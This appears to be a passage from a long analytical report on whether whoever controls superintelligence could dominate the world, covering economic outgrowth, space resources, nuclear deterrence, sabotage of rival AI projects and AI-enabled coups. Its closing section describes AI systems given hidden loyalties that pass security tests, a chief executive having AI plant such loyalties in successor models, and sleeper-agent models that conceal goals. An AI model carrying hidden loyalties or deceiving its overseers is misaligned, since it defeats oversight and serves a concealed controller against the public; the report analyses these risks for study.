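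The reply depends on everyone losing about equally. If losing its chip suppliers cut the leader's output from 60 to 20, while the rest of the world kept those suppliers and its output fell only from 40 to 20, the leader would no longer have an advantage. A leader would therefore want to replace its most important suppliers before breaking with them, which would take time and might reveal its plans.

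### New machines on foreign soil

Davidson considers the spread of technology the strongest objection to his argument, and the part he is least sure about. Followers can copy technologies that the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the 20th century by adopting methods that others had already developed. A leader might guard its AI models, but if it sold millions of robots abroad, it could hardly prevent anyone from taking one apart to see how it works.

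Copying would have to be very thorough to hold the shares steady. If each economy in the example gained half as much from the other's output as from its own, the leader would start out growing 4% a year and the follower 3.5%, so the leader would still pull ahead, only more slowly. But followers can grow faster than the leader, as Japan did, when copying is much cheaper than inventing.

The more unusual part of Davidson's argument is that, unless someone intervened, the new industrial economy would start out spread across the world and stay that way. AI supplies thinking, which is worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI would therefore earn a great deal by telling, say, German workers how to use German factories to build better robots. Those robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation.

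Who profited would depend on competition among AI companies. A single American company could charge German manufacturers enough to keep most of the gains. If several companies competed for their business, the manufacturers might keep most of the gains instead. In either case, the German government could tax the factories, and its engineers could study them.

When an American company sells a robot to a German one, both benefit, but German industry also learns how to make robots. The seller has no reason to care about that, so a government that wanted to prevent this would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. A ban would make Americans poorer in the short run and might send customers to Chinese AI companies. Davidson thinks many Americans would also object to shutting out other democracies.

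He sees two ways the effort might happen anyway. An American-led bloc could extend today's controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Or a small group could seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, which would let it block any sale it disliked. The second case resembles what supporters of a permanent ban fear. Diffusion is a strong check on an ordinary government with independent companies and voters, but a weaker one on a group that has already overcome both.

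### Whether a head start of months is enough

A commenter on the essay argued that Davidson had overestimated diffusion because copying happens at human speed. If the leader's economy were advancing a hundred times as fast as usual, a six-month lead would be worth fifty years of ordinary progress. German engineers would still need months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. The commenter added that people might be unable to understand many products that a superintelligence had designed.

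Davidson answered that the Germans would also have AI, either bought from America or somewhat weaker AI from China. The reader replied that AI six months behind would be far too slow during an intelligence explosion, and that a leader would not sell its best AI. The reader also compared foreign factories to those that European empires built in their colonies, which did little to make the colonies powerful.

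Davidson accepted that six months could be a huge advantage at that point. But once improvements in AI software slowed, followers would get AI about as good as the leader's, while the growth of factories and robots might continue for years. The two largely agreed that the answer depended on whether the leader could acquire more than half of the world's useful machinery and factories within about six months.

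Outgrowing the rest of the world would take very fast growth. A leader that starts with a quarter of the world's industry must triple its own to match everyone else's, even if the others build nothing. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that early robot factories would double about once a year, and at that rate tripling would take about 19 months. To triple in six months, the leader's industry would have to double every 3.8 months. At one doubling a year, a country could therefore hold a decisive lead in AI for half a year and end it with about a third of the world's industry.

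### Who would be left out next

The fourth objection is about precedent. If 51 out of 100 people with equal shares of the economy agreed to trade only with one another and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the winners could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first coalition.

Davidson gives four reasons why they might join anyway. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. A shared ideology might hold them together. They might use AI to make binding promises never to split. And if the winner is a single country, its government can stop any part of the economy from breaking away. He finds the arguments from shared ideology and government power most convincing.

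Given his own figures, America's allies would seem to have good reason to worry. The United States produces almost exactly half of the output of the bloc he describes, so once the bloc had outgrown everyone else, the United States would need only a slightly larger share to be able to outgrow its partners. Those partners would have to trust a shared ideology, or a promise enforced by AI, just as they were about to lose the option of trading with anyone else. The fourth reason does not help them, and for people inside the winning country it means only that the government could overrule them.

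### Taking the solar system

Economic growth on Earth would eventually slow as technology approached its limits, and other countries could then catch up. Davidson's second argument is that a leader might use its temporary advantage to take resources that nobody yet owns, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Whoever captured most of the rest would have a vastly larger economy than anyone on Earth and would be very hard to catch up with.

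Davidson distinguishes between making a lead permanent and making it bigger. If each country took space resources in proportion to its output, a country with 90% of the world economy would get 90% of them and keep its dominance, but a country with 60% would get only 60%. A country with 60% could take nearly everything only if moving first brought some special advantage, and Davidson leaves open whether it would. The other countries would have every reason to stop the leader if they saw this coming, unless it could convince them that it would respect their independence.

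The forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that moving first would bring such an advantage. In its scenario, the first mover mines asteroids to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar panels in orbit around the sun. The panels power the mining, which supplies material for more panels, so most of the growth comes near the end. In one example, the first mover spends $500 million to start the process. Four years later the collecting area is about 80 times as large, and a rival would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The first mover might disguise the work as ordinary asteroid mining, but the post gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and even then not for long.

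These numbers imply that the swarm doubles about every seven and a half months, so a three-month head start would give the first mover only about 30% more panels. The advantage is overwhelming only if rivals wait for years. A commenter pointed out that rivals wouldn't wait, because anyone with machines that could build copies of themselves would start using them immediately. Another noted that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet. The post estimates that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years to build. Davidson suggested in the same discussion that a country might gain a decisive advantage from growth on Earth well before space mattered.

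### A single company

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow the world. He thinks this is less likely than a country doing so, but still surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research first and then buying most of the world's chips. It would also have to fend off its own government, which would see its growing industry as a military threat. However, its technology would leak less than a country's, because its managers could refuse any sale that would help competitors.

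The company's main problem would be acquiring enough machinery. Davidson puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, so the company could not buy a majority even if it spent $1 trillion a year. It would have to build machines that built more machines, and do so before anyone else had comparable AI. If it started with $1 trillion of capital and had nine months to grow, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. If its capital doubled once a year, it would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion.

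Davidson would bet against monthly doubling immediately after human-level AI arrives. He later added that the company should be judged by the much stronger AI it would have after an intelligence explosion, which makes the scenario more plausible, though he said in the discussion he would still bet against it.

Suppliers could also hold out for a better deal. Davidson suggested ASML could ask for a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and work with the company's nearest competitor. The reader who had disputed diffusion replied that a superintelligence could hack ASML, poach its staff or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson thought going around ASML would delay the company by many months, because ASML keeps its most valuable knowledge in people's heads and on computers with no internet connection. ASML can wait only if the company has a competitor, so a company that sabotaged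 every other AI project would be in a much stronger position.

### What economists expect

Most economists would reject the first step of the argument because they do not expect AI to speed up growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to American output over ten years with other forecasts of more than 30% growth every year. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, the sceptical side points out that American growth stayed near 2% a year for over a century, through electrification, the chemical industry and computers. If AI has a similar effect, it will not make any country outgrow the rest of the world.

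Even a large boost to growth might not be enough for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. In one RAND model covering 2025 to 2045, AI agents that can act on their own could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. If only the United States got that boost and everyone else continued to grow at 2%, the United States would need about thirty years to go from a quarter of world output to half.

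Other economists doubt that growth could keep accelerating. Jones (2025) models how bottlenecks limit AI's effect on each field of research. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all essential work and finds that output would then grow in line with computing power. Larger economies would therefore outgrow smaller ones only if their computing power grew faster. The United States might still have an advantage, because it has most of the world's AI computing power. If a country's output came to depend mainly on its chips, American output could pass half of the world's total without accelerating growth.

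These forecasts disagree partly because they assume different amounts of automation. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would dramatically raise growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive if the feedback from better technology and higher output outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In one simple simulation, AI did all software research but only 5% of the research in other fields, and growth still became explosive within six years. Anyone who assumes that superintelligence exists has already accepted much of what the sceptics deny, though not that robots can do all the physical work.

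### Two models of who falls behind

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, is the most direct test of Davidson's argument so far. It models a leading and a following bloc, with the leader starting 3 to 24 months ahead in AI quality, AI adoption and hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. These effects widen the lead, while diffusion narrows it. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions and looked at the results after twenty simulated years.

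The blocs were converging in about 20% of the runs. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader ended with at least 100 times the follower's income. In the rest, the gap was growing but still small, with the leader about 30% richer on average.

These percentages depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The most important input is the rate at which a gap in technology grows or shrinks by itself, which Sytsma drew uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5 per year. At −0.3 the gap halves in a little over two years, and at 0.5 it doubles in about 17 months. Any value above zero represents an intelligence explosion, so the chosen range would have produced one in about five eighths of the runs, or about 2,500.

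Of those, 1,942 (nearly four in five) reached the hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the roughly 1,500 runs (about one in eighteen) in which diffusion tended to close the technology gap. In this model, a country can come to dominate without an intelligence explosion, usually by reinvesting its income in hardware, but it rarely does. Followers in the model can also do more if they respond while the gap is small, and they are less likely to reverse it if an intelligence explosion caused it.

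Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) assumes that poor countries automate their economies along the same path as rich ones, but ten years later. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle, where it replaces a worker on $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. In the central scenario, growth in the leading economies rises towards 18% a year, and after 25 years average income in the developing world is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay.

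There are early signs of such a delay. Anthropic (2025) found that people in richer countries use its AI much more, with use in Singapore at 4.6 times the level expected from its population. It warned that gaps between countries, which have recently been narrowing, could widen again as a result. If the leading countries' growth later slowed, the poorer countries could catch up, as they could in Davidson's argument if nobody had taken the resources in space.

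Coefficient Giving does not apply the ten-year delay to China, which it counts among the leading economies because China is already automating its factories quickly. A controller in Washington could therefore leave most of the world's people far behind and still face a rival with a fifth of world output, its own AI and more factory robots than the United States.

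## Whether better AI could overcome nuclear deterrence and pre-emptive attack

Davidson sets aside the use of force in the argument about growth. A nuclear-armed government that expected to fall permanently behind could threaten to use its weapons. It could also try to wreck the leader's AI project before the lead became decisive. A controller who wanted to rule the world would have to overcome both kinds of resistance.

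### What a second strike depends on

A second strike is a state's nuclear retaliation after an enemy attacks it. When two states can each retaliate, neither gains by attacking first. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, treat this as a central reason the United States and the Soviet Union never went to total war.

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale argues that an advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it removes at least one of the conditions that retaliation depends on. Pimpale is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

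| Condition | How an attacker might remove it |
|---|---|
| Enough weapons survive the first strike | Find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos all at once |
| Leaders are able and willing to order retaliation | Kill them, cut their communications or persuade them not to |
| Retaliation would do damage that the attacker cannot accept | Intercept the missiles or shelter the population |

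The last condition depends partly on what the attacker values. Pimpale notes that a dictator may not care how many citizens die. A controller whose machines did most of the work and fighting would need citizens less than past dictators did, and might accept losses that would have deterred those dictators. But the machines would need power stations, factories and data centres, which retaliation could also destroy.

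### Fearon's case that the deterrent would hold

In a chapter of RAND and Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that all three conditions would probably still hold. He intends the argument to cover superintelligence as well as weaker AI.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how nuclear weapons protect a weak state. It has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet no great power can safely invade it. Before 1945, a country that size would have needed a powerful ally. Fearon concludes that even if AI made one country enormously rich, it would gain little ability to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, a country with by far the largest economy still could not dictate terms to a poor one that had a few dozen well-hidden warheads.

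To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could add decoys and move its forces around at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the defender could keep its missile submarines in large lakes, where enemy forces could not follow. Edward Geist, whose book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* Fearon draws on, makes the stronger claim that no computer could combine the sensor data well enough.

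Missile defence has similar problems. The target state can send more missiles, vary their paths or use decoys, and if all that failed, it could deliver its weapons by other means. Russia has already responded to American missile defences by developing a nuclear-powered torpedo. A government can also disconnect its command systems from outside networks more rigorously than it does now. Any disruption to those systems would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the target state recovered.

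Fearon makes a large exception for an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He admits he does not know what anyone could do against it, and says nuclear deterrence might then not be among the five most urgent problems. He also thinks that if AI could have any power consistent with physics, nobody could safely trust even their own government with it, which is very close to the case for a permanent ban.

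The exception is more serious the more persuasive AI can become. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2026 paper titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Persuading people in an experiment is much easier than turning a chain of officers who expect manipulation and can check orders with one another. But Fearon's argument is weaker here than it is for submarines or missiles, because a government cannot replace its leaders' minds with better-protected ones.

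### What a long lead could wear down

Some people doubt that anyone can set such limits in advance. Rendall and colleagues report the suggestion that humans speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence, but it gives no reason to expect any particular method to work. A superintelligence might equally find that protecting a nuclear arsenal is easier than disarming it.

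*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues more specifically that nobody has achieved a disarming strike because the necessary surveillance, missiles and defences would cost far too much, not because physics forbids it. In the paper's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles has the advantage. If AI did most of the design and engineering, the leader's interceptors might cost only $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million. The rival could then fall further behind even as it expanded its arsenal.

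In this example, the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper. Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would only make the two costs equal. Even a tenfold reduction may be optimistic. Research, development and overheads make up roughly half to two thirds of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall two- or threefold. For a tenfold reduction, the companies would also have to make production three to five times cheaper. Pimpale expects larger savings on military products, since much of their price comes from paperwork and security clearances.

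Wealth could make up for some of the difference. A leader with ten times its rival's budget could build ten interceptors for every missile if the two cost the same. So economic growth may matter more against a nuclear power than Fearon allows, but only if the defences work and the rival has no other way to deliver its weapons.

Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that it would also take the leader two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. The three-month lead in the earlier worked example would run out long before then, as would the fifteen-month lead of a developer with more chips. Procurement could lengthen the wait. During those years, a follower that caught up in AI could make its own weapons more cheaply, and the favourable cost ratio would disappear.

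The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a nuclear arsenal only buys time, because a state with nothing like the leader's AI could not improve its forces fast enough and would eventually lose its independence. Fearon thinks that even a state without advanced AI has plenty of countermeasures. These views differ mainly on what happens in a long contest between unequal opponents. The post's conclusion matters less for China, which has strong AI of its own, than for North Korea or Pakistan. Russia is in between, with a vast arsenal but a weak AI industry.

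A threatened state could also restore its deterrent by adopting a more dangerous launch policy. For example, it might launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack, before any warhead landed. Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states might let AI make launch decisions, and cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating retaliation, as a precedent. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear states to avoid such risky uses of AI when they are confident that they could retaliate. If the leader's progress undermined that confidence, the leader might make an accidental war more likely without gaining a usable advantage.

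### How certain an attacker would have to be

The defender can deter an attack without being sure that its retaliation would succeed. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders tend to take even a small chance of catastrophic loss seriously. Suppose a state has 200 warheads, and an attacker has the same independent chance of stopping each one, whether by destroying it on the ground or intercepting it.

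| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 87% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 2% |

An attacker that could stop 99.9% of the warheads would still run almost a one in five risk of losing a city. That figure assumes that warheads fail independently, which real ones would not. Cutting the rival's communications completely might stop every warhead at once, but if the attempt failed, most of them might get through. The attacker would then care mainly about the chance that this one operation would work.

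The controller would also have to believe the estimate. An aligned superintelligence would not lie to its controller about the odds, but an honest forecast can be wrong, and nobody could test this one. Fearon thinks even good models would give little reason for confidence, because they would rest on assumptions about an event that has never happened. A controller might still trust a system that had been right about everything else. Some rulers have taken enormous gambles on much worse information, and nuclear deterrence has never been guaranteed to stop them.

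### What nuclear weapons would not prevent

A nuclear threat is believable only when enough is at stake. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can therefore win if it cares more about the outcome. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani call this a "balance of nerves" in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The United States is about fifteen times as rich as Russia but cannot simply impose its will, because Russia can threaten to retaliate.

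A government would presumably accept a high risk of nuclear war to preserve its own existence, but much less over a foreign market, a distant ally or a damaged computer system. A patient controller could therefore take many small steps, none of them worth a nuclear war. Mueller is certain that some attacks are too limited or ambiguous to carry much risk of a nuclear response, although neither side can be sure where the threshold lies.

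This suggests how a leader could gain the years that Pimpale thinks it would need. The leader could quietly corrupt its rivals' training runs, hire away their researchers and buy out their suppliers, and so keep its lead without fighting. Pimpale defines a decisive advantage as the ability, and a plausible political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. A victim could declare that it would treat interference with its AI as an attack on its survival. But it would have to notice the interference, then convince the leader that it would risk the destruction of its own cities over a failed training run.

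Most countries have no nuclear weapons. Fearon expects AI to make armies more effective against these countries, though he guesses that it would help defenders more than attackers once both sides had it. Many rely on a nuclear-armed ally, which would have to risk its own cities to protect them. So a controller might dominate a large part of the world while leaving the nuclear powers alone. This would fall short of the complete world domination Bostrom describes, but the continued independence of China or Russia would do little for people in the conquered countries.

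### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

Rivals could act before the leader finishes building superintelligence. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a kind of deterrence for this period called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and each state would hold back because it expected this.

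Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that no government could rely on a rival's promise not to misuse superintelligence, so each has a strong motive to stop the others from getting it alone. Each also has the means, they say, because AI companies have poor security and depend on huge data centres and fragile supply chains. A state could begin with espionage and covert interference, then move to cyberattacks or physical damage if the rival carried on. They believe governments will be tempted to do this whether or not anyone endorses their proposal, and hope to make it safer through agreed steps, inspections and regular talks about what each side would not tolerate.

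MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but a state practising it acts before the danger has arrived instead of retaliating after an attack, as a nuclear state does. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and a co-author, objects that sabotage is less reliable than nuclear retaliation and that victims may not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the saboteur doesn't need its victim to know, because a project that keeps failing won't produce a superintelligence, whoever is responsible.

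If MAIM worked reliably, no controller would command a superintelligence that others lacked, at least until states agreed on how to build one. It would then prevent unchecked power without a permanent ban. It would not limit a controller who already had a decisive advantage, so rivals would have to act before then.

### Where the line would be

Rivals would have to agree on when to act, or at least each decide for itself. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest acting at the point when AIs research and build their own successors without human involvement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, examines the assumption that outsiders can detect a dangerous level of progress and stop it before a smarter AI appears. Abecassis fears that the last stage could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasters expect months or years, and that states could choose an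 earlier limit if they had good inspections.

They also argue that a threat doesn't have to be precise. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested this by shutting down the American power grid.

Events at Anthropic show why fully automated research might still be a hard line to use. When METR visited, AI was already speeding up the company's research, but people still did essential parts of it, so by that standard no rival yet had reason to attack. If the human share of the work shrinks gradually, the case for attacking may never grow much stronger from one day to the next. And a rival that relied on public information would know only what Anthropic had chosen not to redact.

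Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, adds that the threat works only if each government believes that superintelligence is coming, and that another government believes this too and would act decisively. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it guessed, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Governments were far surer of what a nuclear bomb could do than they are of what superintelligence could do. Leaders could easily decide that the danger was exaggerated, or that they could wait another month.

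### Hidden projects and the risk of escalation

Hendrycks and Khoja rely on data centres being too large and hot to hide underground, but this argument has weakened since they made it. Kaplan's figures suggest that training a frontier model takes little enough computation that a state could spread it across several ordinary data centres. A large automated research programme would be harder to hide, because its experiments also use a lot of computing power. Destroying a data centre would also do little good if the leader had copied its best model to other sites.

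Mowshowitz doubts that sabotage would delay a project by more than months, and expects sabotage to get harder as AIs take over the work and check for errors. A delay of a few months may still be enough if the leader is only three months ahead. The rival needs to act before the leader's AI can defend the project, and has to expect sabotage in return.

An attack large enough to set the leader back years would be hard to keep secret. Mueller says no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously. A state might be able to hide its role in a cyberattack or in sabotage by a bribed employee, but such attacks would probably do less damage. If they proved ineffective, the government behind them would have to choose between giving up and risking war with a nuclear power.

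If the leading state guards its AI models against theft, it also makes sabotage harder, so a rival may conclude that it has to strike before the defences are ready. If the leading state stays vulnerable to reassure its rivals, it makes theft and sabotage easier. Mueller thinks that no state can both fully protect itself and fully reassure its rivals. He also thinks China might prefer to let the Americans develop advanced AI first, then steal or copy it and put it to better use. A state that expected to catch up in this way would have little reason to attack.

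### When people believe that a race can be won

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the prospect of a decisive advantage is a reason not to race for superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would defeat even nuclear powers and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, a rival should regard the project as a threat to its survival and consider attacking it early, when a limited war might still be possible.

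They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. Rivals might not understand the stakes, but then they would not be racing. The leader might keep its progress secret, which they think unlikely for such a large project. Or rivals might think they had a good chance of winning themselves, in which case the race would be so close that anyone who slowed down for safety would risk losing. Weak security would let rivals keep up by stealing the leader's work, while security strong enough to stop them would give them more reason to attack.

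Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma and illustrate it with made-up values. If both states hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let p be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth

2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11%. On these numbers, two states would need very little trust to avoid a race.

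The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, holding back would be the better choice only if each state were more than 50% confident that the other would do the same. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the other did. That is the prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing but reject themselves.

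Katzke and Futerman rate racing alone so low because the winner might trigger a war, lose control of its AI or destroy democracy at home. If the AI obeys, the danger of losing control disappears and racing becomes more attractive. A ruler who wants unchecked power may even see the end of democracy as a benefit. The trust dilemma is therefore a better description of a government acting for its citizens than of the controller whom supporters of a ban fear.

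Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that even mistaken fear can cause a war. A government that wrongly believed its nuclear forces had become vulnerable might fire first in a crisis. Misjudgement is likely because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, and cyberattacks might already have weakened one side without its knowledge. Each side could then enter a war expecting to win.

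Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would attack deliberately to stop an AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not work, and it is hard to imagine a government starting a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. But American leaders accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to attack if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's data centres. A dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could give it another reason to fight. They do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

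A war of this kind would support an argument against building superintelligence, because the attempt could kill millions of people even if nobody gained a decisive advantage. That argument is different from step 2 of the argument for a ban, which the war would not support because a leader whose data centres had been destroyed would not dominate anyone.

### Four years with the only atomic bombs

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It had used two to destroy cities, and no enemy could retaliate in kind. If sole possession of a revolutionary weapon were enough for world domination, the United States could have achieved it then.

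The early American nuclear advantage was smaller than it sounds. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and about fifty in mid-1948. Crews needed about two days to assemble each one, and only about thirty bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack seventy Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

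The monopoly did not give Washington much power to coerce Moscow either. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, and the Western powers supplied the city by air. Stalin evidently doubted that the Americans would use the bomb in a dispute over Berlin, much as Fearon's auction would predict.

Some senior American officers wanted a preventive war while the Soviet Union still could not retaliate. According to Pimpale, the idea never got past a strategy exercise. The reasons included doubts about whether it would work, as well as moral and political objections. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950 as "the weapon of dictators", and the Air Force suspended the head of its war college that year for advocating it.

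In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the following month, with help from stolen American designs, and ended the American monopoly. The United States kept an advantage for several more years because the Soviet Union had few means of striking it. Even so, Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, recoiled from how many people a nuclear war would kill. The chance to attack without massive retaliation faded as Soviet bombers, and then missiles, became able to reach American cities.

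This is good evidence that a huge technological lead doesn't always produce domination, and that a determined rival may close it within a few years. It is weaker evidence that nobody could have used the lead to dominate. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home in 1945 and made only a modest effort to build bombs in the first years of peace. A government bent on conquest might have built many more before 1949. Truman's objections don't settle step 2, because they show only what he was willing to do and step 2 is about what a controller could do.

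A controller today would be in a weaker position than Truman in one respect, because rivals already have nuclear weapons, while Truman faced no nuclear-armed rival until 1949. The controller would be in a stronger position in another respect, because copies of a superintelligence could design better bombs, run factories and find spies all at once, which atomic bombs could not do, and the controller would need only enough chips to run them.

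Truman also had no way to keep the nuclear monopoly without starting a war to stop the Soviet programme, and he and his successor found the loss of life that would involve intolerable. The controller of a superintelligence might be able to delay a rival's research for years by introducing errors that the rival's scientists never noticed. Mueller warns that the first state to develop advanced AI might attack others to preserve its advantage. If it could do so without killing anyone, the scruples that helped restrain Washington in the 1940s would be much less of an obstacle.

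## Who inside the leading country could stop the controller

Foreign rivals can keep a controller out of their own countries without helping anyone inside the controller's country. North Korea's nuclear weapons protect its ruler from foreign armies, including any that might want to free the population. A controller who could not subdue a single nuclear power might still rule at home with the same protection from foreign intervention.

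*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize a state, acknowledges that outside powers might prevent coup leaders from making their rule permanent. It adds that states might instead sign treaties not to interfere with one another, and that those treaties could also become permanent. Stopping a controller would therefore fall mostly to people in the same country.

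### Why rulers need people who can refuse

Even dictators depend on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Davidson and colleagues argue that this dependence naturally spreads power through society, because all these people can refuse.

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building and voted to end martial law while many of the soldiers held back. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to have the lawmakers dragged out and that he had not obeyed. Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it.

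A plot is also harder to hide when it needs more people. Suppose a plot needs twenty people, and each has a 10% chance of refusing and reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If AI does the work of fifteen of them, the plotters need only five people, and the chance rises to 59%. This assumes that people decide independently, but they don't. A soldier who sees others hesitate is more likely to hesitate too, which may be how Yoon's order failed.

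Obedient AI could remove both obstacles, since it would neither hold back nor warn anyone. How many people it would have to replace depends on whether the controller is trying to seize power or keep it. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could stop other forces from intervening, so a plotter might need only a small automated force to seize power. Keeping power takes many more people. Until machines can run factories, power stations and farms, a general strike could bring down a new government even after it had defeated all armed resistance in the capital. Once machines can do that work, Davidson and colleagues think strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing, and the new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped with the coup.

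People operate nearly all of the United States' military equipment, as Steckler describes, so a president who ordered an illegal seizure of power in December 2026 would need a great many of them to obey.

The need for people also restrains governments that nobody is trying to overthrow. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have served their citizens' interests reliably only because they needed citizens to take part. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits rather than on people's work would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Oil states offer a rough parallel, since several of the richest are absolute monarchies. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. If the parallel holds, whether a state keeps representing its citizens depends largely on how strong its institutions are before the AI revenue arrives.

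### How obedient AI could replace them

Alignment leaves open whom an AI obeys. An army could build its AI to follow a lawful chain of command, in which a court ruling overrides a president's order. That AI would be as obedient as one loyal only to the president, but of no use for a coup. Davidson and colleagues worry about systems with a "singular" loyalty to one person at the top of an institution. They expect armies to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but think competition with other countries could easily rush them. A powerful head of state could then press for systems that put the leader's commands first, whatever the law required.

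Loyal AI could be dangerous even if the army never used it. A government could use it to watch people, censor them and find its opponents. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* calls this route "autocratisation" and notes that the leader may first have been elected. This route needs few new machines, so slow progress in robotics would hardly delay it.

Loyalties can also be secret. An AI system might appear to serve the public and pass its security tests while working for someone else. It would be aligned in the sense used here, but its controller would not be the person its users thought. The head of an AI company is best placed to arrange this. If AIs did all of the company's research, the chief executive could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after. Eventually governments and armies would be using the compromised systems.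 Researchers have already built small demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. Davidson and colleagues warn that overseers may struggle to find such loyalties if the company's technology is well ahead of their own.

For now, a chief executive who tried this would need help. METR found in October 2026 that AI could not yet do much on its own in the most important parts of Anthropic's model training, so the people doing that work would have to join in or fail to notice. This protection weakens as AI takes over their jobs.

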